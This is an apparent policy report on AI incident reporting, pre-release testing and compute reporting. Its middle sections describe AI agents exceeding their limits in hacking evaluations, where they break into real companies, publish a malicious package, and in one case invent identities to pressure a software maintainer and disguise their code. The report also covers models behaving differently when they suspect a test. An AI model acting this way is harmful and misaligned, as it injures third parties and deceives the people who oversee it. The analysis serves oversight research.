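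Reports can also lack details that an investigator needs. Anthropic's public account of the government form did not identify the agency that had received it, and the State Department supplied the number of visa applications separately. News outlets disagree about when the model filed most of them. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, says a State Department official confirmed that 19 applications were filed in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts the 19 in August 2026. If the earlier date is right, those applications went unreported for about 14 months. If the later date is right, a model filed them after Anthropic had begun its review. A standard form with fields for the date, the model's version, its instructions and the system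 affected would settle such questions.

After a report arrives, someone has to investigate it and tell others what to look for. GovAI says that voluntary investigations of cases such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but that their narrow scope left important questions open. The best example of a lesson spreading came after OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found four break-ins and then encouraged other laboratories to review their records too. Other companies might have begun such searches sooner if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident when its employees first knew of it.

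### The delays of 2026

The known dates show where the time went:

| Episode | Event | Developer detects it | Those affected learn of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications on a State Department website (Anthropic) | One in May 2026; 19 in August of 2025 or 2026 | Probably during the review that began in July 2026 | 8 October | 9 October |
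| Entry into the Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 2026 | August | 10 September | September |
| Break-ins at three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | After 21 July | Anthropic says it has notified them | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | Anthropic says it has notified the victim | September |

The April date comes from the Anadolu Agency's July 2026 report on the break-ins, and the date the fourth break-in became public comes from Reuters. PhillyVoice says that Anthropic alerted the Philadelphia police on 8 October, but the police gave the date as 7 October. Anthropic and the police met on the 8th, which may explain the difference.

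Accounts conflict over what the agent obtained in the Medicare case. *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), citing the BBC, says the agent accessed private data. OpenAI says it found no sign of access to patients' records.

Where the dates are clear, most of the delay came before detection. The call to the police came 81 days after the false tip, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. As in the Medicare case, a stricter reporting deadline would not have shortened the longer part of the delay.

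The table also includes only incidents that companies eventually found and disclosed, so the typical delay is probably longer than these dates suggest.

### How the losses multiply

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents drops out at each step, but invented numbers show how quickly the losses build up. Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year that a law would want companies to report. Somebody detects 60% of them. Of those, people recognise 50% as the work of an AI system and as reportable. Companies report 80% of the events they recognise, and 70% of the reports contain enough detail to be usable. The authority ends up with

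1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 168 usable reports.

Of 1,000 events, 600 remain after the first step, then 300, 240 and finally 168. The authority learns about roughly one in six, although no step loses more than half of those that reach it.

The same arithmetic shows which single repair would help most. If companies reported every incident they recognised, the number of usable reports would rise from 168 to 210. Making every report usable would instead raise it to 240, perfect detection to 280, and perfect recognition to 336. With these numbers, fines for concealment would achieve less than clear definitions and trained staff. But if companies reported only 20% of the incidents they recognised, the authority would have 42 usable reports, and ending concealment would multiply that by five. A legislator therefore needs some idea of which step is weakest before choosing a remedy.

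Fixing one step can also make another worse. If heavy fines pushed reporting up from 80% to 95% but led companies to look less hard for incidents, so that detection fell from 60% to 40%, the authority would receive 133 usable reports, fewer than before. The authority couldn't tell why from the figures, because a company that stops looking for incidents appears to have a good record.

The reports that reach the authority are also a skewed sample. An event that injures someone, or that hits a company with a strong security team, is more likely to be among them than a false form in a spam folder. Subtle failures and incidents whose victims have few resources will tend to be missing.

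### Counts and rates

The number of reported incidents does not show how safe a system is unless one also knows how much people use it. A rate divides incidents by exposure, a measure of use such as tasks, hours or miles. In an example from the PhillyVoice article, written by a law professor, if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, they will make it about 100 times a day.

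Suppose use grows tenfold while developers make the mistake five times rarer. The count doubles to 200 a day, although each task has become much safer. A regulator that saw only the count might conclude the technology was getting worse. The count still matters, because twice as many people have to deal with the mistake, but the regulator can't use it to judge whether the developers' safety work is succeeding.

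Choosing the right measure of exposure is harder for AI agents than for cars. Dividing Anthropic's break-ins by 481 million transcripts, for example, would be misleading because the model may have had no route to the internet in many of those runs. The number of runs in which a model could reach outside systems would be a better basis, but developers would have to supply it, and a developer that wrongly believes its tests are offline can't supply it correctly.

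A rising count may also mean that reporting has improved. In the calculation above, if better training raised recognition from 50% to 75%, the number of usable reports would grow from 168 to 252 from the same 1,000 events. Similarly, the cluster of disclosures between July and October 2026 came partly from companies searching old records, and one of the incidents dated from January. An authority that records the dates of both the event and the report can at least separate old incidents from new ones.

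### Medicine, aviation and automated cars

Older reporting systems provide figures on under-reporting, and those from medicine are discouraging. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of drug side effects that went unreported. The median was 94%. Most serious side effects also went unreported. In the general-practice studies that allowed a comparison, the median was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, while in hospital studies it was still 95% for serious ones.

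Doctors face much the same attribution problem as the victims of AI agents. A patient's rash may be a reaction to the drug, to another drug or to an illness, and a busy doctor may not ask which. A reporting system that misses most cases can still alert a regulator to a rare and distinctive reaction, because a few reports may be enough, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a reaction occurs.

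Aviation shows that far better coverage is possible. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, even though reporting is voluntary. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the only source for 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%.

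Bird strikes, however, are an easy case for incident reporting. They often leave visible evidence, and the bird's involvement is not in dispute. Pilots also have little to fear from reporting one, since it is rarely their fault.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with the harder case of people reporting their own mistakes. NASA has run it since 1976 so that pilots and air traffic controllers don't have to report to the FAA, which can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, as long as there was no accident or crime and the pilot has had no recent violations. The system has received around 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

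The nearest working equivalent for AI is a crash-reporting rule for cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The duty applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies don't have to decide whether the software was at fault, so the order avoids much of the difficulty with attribution and recognition.

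NHTSA's first figures, published in June 2022, included 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, of which Tesla had reported 273. NHTSA cautioned against comparing manufacturers because the figures still did not account for the number of vehicles on the road or the distance they had travelled. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, whereas some competitors often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Comparing the totals would therefore have made a company look worse for detecting more of its crashes.

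Reports under the order have also been incomplete or late. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. In 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had reported some crashes months after they happened. NHTSA could act in both cases because the companies were legally required to report and it had other evidence to compare with their reports.

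A law for AI developers could borrow the 30-second rule's main idea by requiring a report whenever an agent in a supposedly isolated test reaches an outside computer, whatever the cause and whether or not anyone is harmed. This would have covered Anthropic's break-ins once the company found them, but not the false tip, because that test gave the model internet access on purpose. The law would therefore also need a broader reporting duty that relies on judgement.

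### Repairs and their costs

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare, and identified seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make:

- the policy goal, which can be learning how to prevent harm or holding someone accountable for it
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the system covers safety, rights or security incidents
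- how close to harm an event must come, from a mere hazard to actual damage
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named openly, known only in confidence or anonymous
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing information, making it public, auditing the company or taking regulatory action

They find that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. A voluntary system that asks people to report directly to a regulator will fail if they expect to be fined. The answer may be two systems, one in which companies and employees can report candidly and another in which members of the public can trigger an audit.

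Who reports affects detection most directly. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, from flight attendants to technicians. MedWatch, the US system for problems with medicines, has one main channel with different forms for different people. AI might also need separate channels or forms, since a developer, the business that deploys its model and the person harmed may each know part of what happened. More channels bring more duplicates, though, and somebody has to match reports that describe the same event in different words.

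Public databases of AI incidents do not fill this role yet. Wei and Heim argue that the databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to prevent similar incidents. In eight of the nine industries they studied, reporting did not rely on independent databases alone.

GovAI makes seven recommendations for AI in particular. The costs in this table are inferences rather than GovAI's own estimates:

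| Weakness | GovAI's recommendation | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can ignore events that narrowly avoid harm | Make reporting of near misses mandatory | More reports to write and read, with a risk that serious ones get lost |
| Some rules miss events before release | Cover incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use | Authorities must protect details of unreleased models; testers may probe less if every finding creates paperwork |
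| Victims can't tell whose agent entered their systems | Require more reliable attribution of agents | Technical work, some loss of privacy for users, and little help against criminals who remove the identifying marks |
| Evidence disappears before anyone investigates | Specify which data developers must preserve | Storage, and the danger of keeping large stores of private conversations |
| Companies fear that candour will cost them | Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Weaker accountability |
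| Companies investigate themselves | Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Scarce experts, access to trade secrets, and perhaps slower recovery |
| The same failure recurs elsewhere | Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | Staff to follow up, and some risk that attackers learn about weaknesses |

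Of these, data preservation may bring the most benefit for the effort, since it makes every later step possible. In August, Anthropic could find a break-in from January because it still had the transcripts. But none of the seven recommendations expressly requires companies to search the records they keep. Requiring them to scan test records every few weeks for unexpected internet access would address the longest delays of 2026. Anthropic's search suggests that a large developer could do this, at least as a first automatic pass, though it would be laborious. The scans would also need an independent check, because Anthropic's first search missed a whole batch.

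### Candour and liability

A *safe harbour* is a rule that protects a company from certain penalties if it meets set conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly and honestly. The case for one is that companies know things outsiders can't easily discover, and will share less if each report becomes evidence against them. The objection is that a company could report a serious failure, claim immunity, and leave the people it harmed without compensation or even the evidence to seek it.

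Healthcare shows that the worry is realistic. A 2005 US law lets hospitals share patient safety information with expert organisations without having to hand it over in lawsuits. One hospital relied on that law to withhold incident reports from an injured patient's family. The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital in 2017, because Florida law required it to keep those records anyway and gave patients a right to see them. The family got this ruling only after litigation that many injured people could not afford.

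Aviation's protection is narrower, which may be why it has lasted. It covers unintentional violations but not accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. It also mostly protects individuals, who could lose their livelihoods. An AI company has lawyers and can treat a fine as a business expense, so it has a weaker claim to sympathy. But a company is also better able to hide what happened, so an authority may need to offer it something in return for early information.

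A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the facts in it. An authority could promise not to base a fine on a prompt and honest report, while victims remained free to sue and to obtain the underlying transcripts in court. It could deny this protection to companies that had been reckless, hidden earlier incidents or failed to fix a known fault. Near misses would be the easiest place to start, since they usually leave nobody to compensate.

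An authority might still learn from a protected report about conduct that deserves punishment and be unable to act on it. Companies might also still hesitate to report if they thought a report would help a future claimant find the right transcripts. The size of either effect is uncertain, which is a good reason to run a pilot, as GovAI has called for. The number of reports would be a poor measure of the pilot's success, since it could rise for many other reasons. Evaluators would have to compare the reports with incidents found in some other way, such as an independent search of a sample of transcripts.

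## Testing models before release

A pre-deployment evaluation can reveal a danger before anything has gone wrong. How much it reveals depends on what the testers try and how many times they try it.

### What testers measure

A *capability test* measures what a model can do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking skill with 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, making it the second model to complete it.

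Nobody had to attack a real company with GPT-5.5 for the British government to learn this.

A *behaviour test* measures what a model tends to do when it could act in several ways. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service's login credential and used it to read Slack messages.

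But UK AISI found that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be right, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in a hacking exercise. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another.

Testers also attack a model's safeguards, for instance by searching for jailbreaks. This measures the protection around the model rather than the model itself. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, because the developer's filters are not part of them.

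In a *human uplift trial*, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other an ordinary internet search, and compare their performance on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. If 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 4 of 40 without it, the model raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. An incident report can't provide this comparison. If someone makes a poison after consulting a chatbot, investigators can establish what happened, but they will struggle to determine whether the person could have made it just as well using a library book.

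### How much a clean result proves

Testers know how many times they ran the model, so they can calculate how much evidence a test provides when it finds no problems. An authority reading incident reports usually has to guess the number of runs.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

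(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still fail once in 1,000 uses. If people use it 10 million times a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show it. Testers would need 3 million clean trials to lower the limit to 10 failures a day, and 30 million to lower it to one.

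Capability tests are easier to interpret when the result is positive. Two successes in ten attempts show that GPT-5.5 can do the task, although its true success rate remains very uncertain (the 95% range is about 3% to 56%).

Socket reports 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra, or about one in 1,600. Even at this improved rate, 10 million such tasks a day would produce about 6,300 flags. A flag does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, but a developer would still have thousands of cases to check each day.

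### Forecasting rare behaviour

Few testers can run millions of trials, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from small tests. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour, rather than recording a single pass or failure. They then study the prompts in the sample with the highest probabilities.

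The success rate of the most effective prompt rises in a regular way as the sample grows. In an invented example, the most effective of 100 prompts draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the most effective of 1,000 does so once in 100. These probabilities are 10^−4 and 10^−2, so the exponent has halved. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the most effective of 10,000 will work once in 10 tries, and the most effective of 100,000 about once in three. A developer could predict this after testing only 1,000 prompts, even though none of them worked often enough to look alarming.

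The method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Using only the ten highest scores, it fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, then extends the line to produce the forecast.

Jones and colleagues tried this on older Claude models with prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemicals or biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about release, but a developer with only the clean test results would have had no estimate.

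The largest simulated deployment was a thousand times the size of the test, and real deployments can be much larger. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. The 3/n rule depends on a similar assumption, which is the one most likely to fail in practice.

If testers leave out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use, and the model fails on 5% of those requests, then 10 million uses a day would produce 5,000 such failures daily. The testers could have run 3 million trials of other kinds of request without a failure and still have missed the problem. Attackers make real use differ even more from the tests, because they choose prompts for their effect and change them when they fail. The trials may also be less independent than they look. Running 30 prompts 100 times each produces 3,000 trials, but they reveal little about how the model handles other prompts.

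### What tests miss

A model may fail a capability test only because the testers didn't find a way to bring the capability out. If GPT-5.5's true success rate on the simulated break-in is 20%, a tester who tried once would have had an 80% chance of concluding that the model couldn't do it, and one who tried three times would still have had a 51% chance. Testers respond by making more attempts and using better tools and versions of the model with weaker safeguards. They can also retrain a copy to draw out a behaviour, or search automatically for prompts that trigger it. Jones and colleagues warn that with such searches, testers can look in the wrong place or find failures too rare ever to occur in use. More effort makes testers less likely to miss a capability, but a finding that a model lacks one always depends on how much effort they made.

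Models may also behave differently when something in their input suggests they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits how far its results for Astra apply to other settings. A test might understate risk because the model behaves better than it would in use, or overstate risk because the model takes a harmful action in a situation it treats as make-believe.

Anthropic met the second problem when it simulated one of the 2026 break-ins. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic could not tell how worried to be. Testers can make their exercises more realistic, as OpenAI did by using tasks from its own staff's work, or change the evidence a model sees and check whether its actions change. Neither method guarantees that a model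 will behave the same way in use.

A model's behaviour can also change after testing, because businesses that build on it usually give it a *system prompt*, or standing instructions such as "you are a health assistant". Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how likely each made a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. From a few hundred system prompts, they could forecast the worst results with an average error of about five percentage points. This suggests testers can prepare for some of the variety in later use. However, the experiment used multiple-choice questions, which don't cover all the harm a model could do when it can send emails or make payments.

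Retesting a model after each important change requires somebody to decide which changes are important. Such changes don't always alter the model's weights. For example, a developer can add a powerful new tool.

Testing before release can also come too late, because staff may use a model for months before the public does. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved an internal research model, and another involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), about one of its own evaluations that went wrong, warns that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from misuse of public models. Developers could test a model before giving it to their own staff, but they are often still training it then, so the results would soon be out of date.

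The last gap is the hardest to close, because testers cannot write a test for a situation they have not imagined. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found in the break-ins. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the break-ins it built one, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The exercise would presumably have produced much the same result before release. Incident reports have their clearest advantage here, because testers can use them to decide what to add. Anthropic expects that other gaps of this kind remain.

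### Tests that caused incidents

Those break-ins resulted from tests meant to measure the danger of AI hacking. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. It told the three organisations and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, on 27 July, and the public on 30 July.

The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

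In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company of the same name that it found online. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

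Anthropic found these six runs among 141,006. A random check of 3,000 of those runs would have had about an 88% chance of missing all six. The OECD's public incident monitor now has an entry on the break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which attributes them to the misconfigured test environments.

Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents between July and September, so a regulator who had closed the case in July would have recorded the wrong cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with stronger hints that the network was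 real, and the model's actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

UK AISI detected its own incident after about three days, while Anthropic's earliest break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The activity at AISI started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

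UK AISI had run seven models through its hacking exercises 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

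Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure is not a reliable failure rate. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The runs therefore lacked the independence that the 3/n rule requires.

Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, draws the main distinction between the two cases. Anthropic's models got online by mistake, while UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some they could not, but didn't explain what they could do on the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible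 to solve within the rules.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute concedes that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models improved. It is adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

Those controls may make the tests less realistic. A model that cannot download tools may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands, and a visibly sealed environment may reveal to the model that it is being tested. But an evaluator that lets agents act freely on strangers' computers creates risk as well as measuring it. Evaluators, including government ones, should have the same duty to report incidents as developers. UK AISI published its account, but the reporting laws described earlier put the duty on the companies that make or supply AI systems.

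### Who gets to test in the United States

American developers decide whether to let the government test a model before release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to CAISSI, then called CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the companies supply versions with reduced safeguards and that testing can happen in classified facilities.

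President Trump created a second route on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Its threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas most laws use training compute. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, according to a White House official who spoke to Stanciuc for *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

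The American AI Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would make testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Dangers in view | When and for how long | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | CAISSI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Before release | No |
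| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA with other agencies | Hacking | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The NSA | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | 30 days, with a possible 30 more, before release and after substantial modifications | Yes |

The executive order expressly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but withdrew it over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness.

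Accounts of the earlier drafts differ. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes 90 days of mandatory testing, while Tech Policy Press reports that the May draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing. Several drafts circulated, so both may be right.

A voluntary scheme can still create pressure to take part. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the order sets up a lasting system, with classified benchmarks and a government-managed review window. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, records the industry's fear that a voluntary system will later become mandatory. Outside the scheme, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's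 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The secret standard

Outsiders cannot see the test that decides which models the order covers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper also criticises the lack of published criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that brings early access to the most advanced models.

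Some of the secrecy is justified. A published hacking test could teach attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The Federation's proposal allows for this secrecy. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, would check the assessments, and government agencies would make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. These checks would take time and money, but they would address the main objection without requiring the test to be published.

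CAISI has a different weakness in that no law establishes it. A bipartisan draft bill would establish it in law and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is more than six times the budget Delo reported.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

The argument for mandatory testing is that a company can withdraw its consent to a voluntary test when the test would be most useful. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About a month earlier, UK AISI had described how the previous version deceived people during a test. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason for withholding the model, but a government that relies on consent cannot require access whatever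 the reason. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he presented the bill as a way to deploy AI safely and still "win the race".

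Opponents worry that a review of up to 60 days would set companies back in that race, because important models come out every few weeks and a rival abroad would not have to wait. The government would also collect sensitive details of the most advanced models in one place, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a target for attackers even under the voluntary scheme. All the leading American developers already have agreements with CAISSI, so a legal duty might at first change little about who gets tested. It would matter when a company would otherwise refuse, and the Mythos 5.1 episode suggests that this happens.

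Under the bill, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. To limit delays, they could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. A shortage of testers would therefore let models through unreviewed, and the shortage would be worst when several companies had models ready at once. Submitted models would be reliably tested only if Congress funded enough staff for those busy periods.

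The reviews would focus on what a model could help someone do, such as mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. In the July 2026 incidents, however, agents went beyond the task their operators had set. The NSA could measure a model's hacking skill correctly and still not know whether the model would use that skill on a third party's computer.

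## Reporting the computing power used to train models

An authority can ask to test a model only if it knows that someone is building it. Through compute reporting, the authority can learn this months before the model is finished.

In a compute report, a developer tells an authority that it is training, or plans to train, a model with more than a certain amount of compute. A cloud provider reports which customers rent that much. People often discuss compute thresholds together with these reports, but a threshold on its own only determines which companies must meet some other requirement, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting incidents. It doesn't give the authority any figures.

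Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks if its model crosses 10^25 FLOP or is going to, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024). California and New York use compute as a threshold, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts at 10^26 FLOP in both states. New York's disclosure statements should at least give officials a list of large frontier developers.

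Reporting by cloud providers is still mostly a proposal. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only developers.

### How to estimate training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. So

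training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. The same model would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters. If this model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, although a user downloading it would still receive all 400 billion.

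An outsider can also estimate the total from the hardware. Heim and Koessler use the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At full speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so the example model would need roughly 190,000 chip-weeks. Chips rarely reach full speed in training, and if they averaged 40% of it, 16,000 of them would take about seven months. A cloud provider could make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the customer's code or data.

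People disagree about which computing to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because later refinement usually adds about 1% more computing and developers and their customers repeat it many times. The EU Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

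Counting the compute used to refine a model after pre-training can change whether a law covers a model close to its threshold. Suppose pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later refinement adds 14%, the highest share Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024, apart from one small robotics model. The total is 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California's law, so the law would cover the model. It would not if only pre-training counted.

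### Executive Order 14110 and what followed

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about current or planned work on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to describe how they protected the models' weights and share red-teaming results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whatever they used the clusters for.

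The general threshold was meant for future models. Heim and Koessler note that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, though researchers estimated that one biology model had passed the lower threshold.

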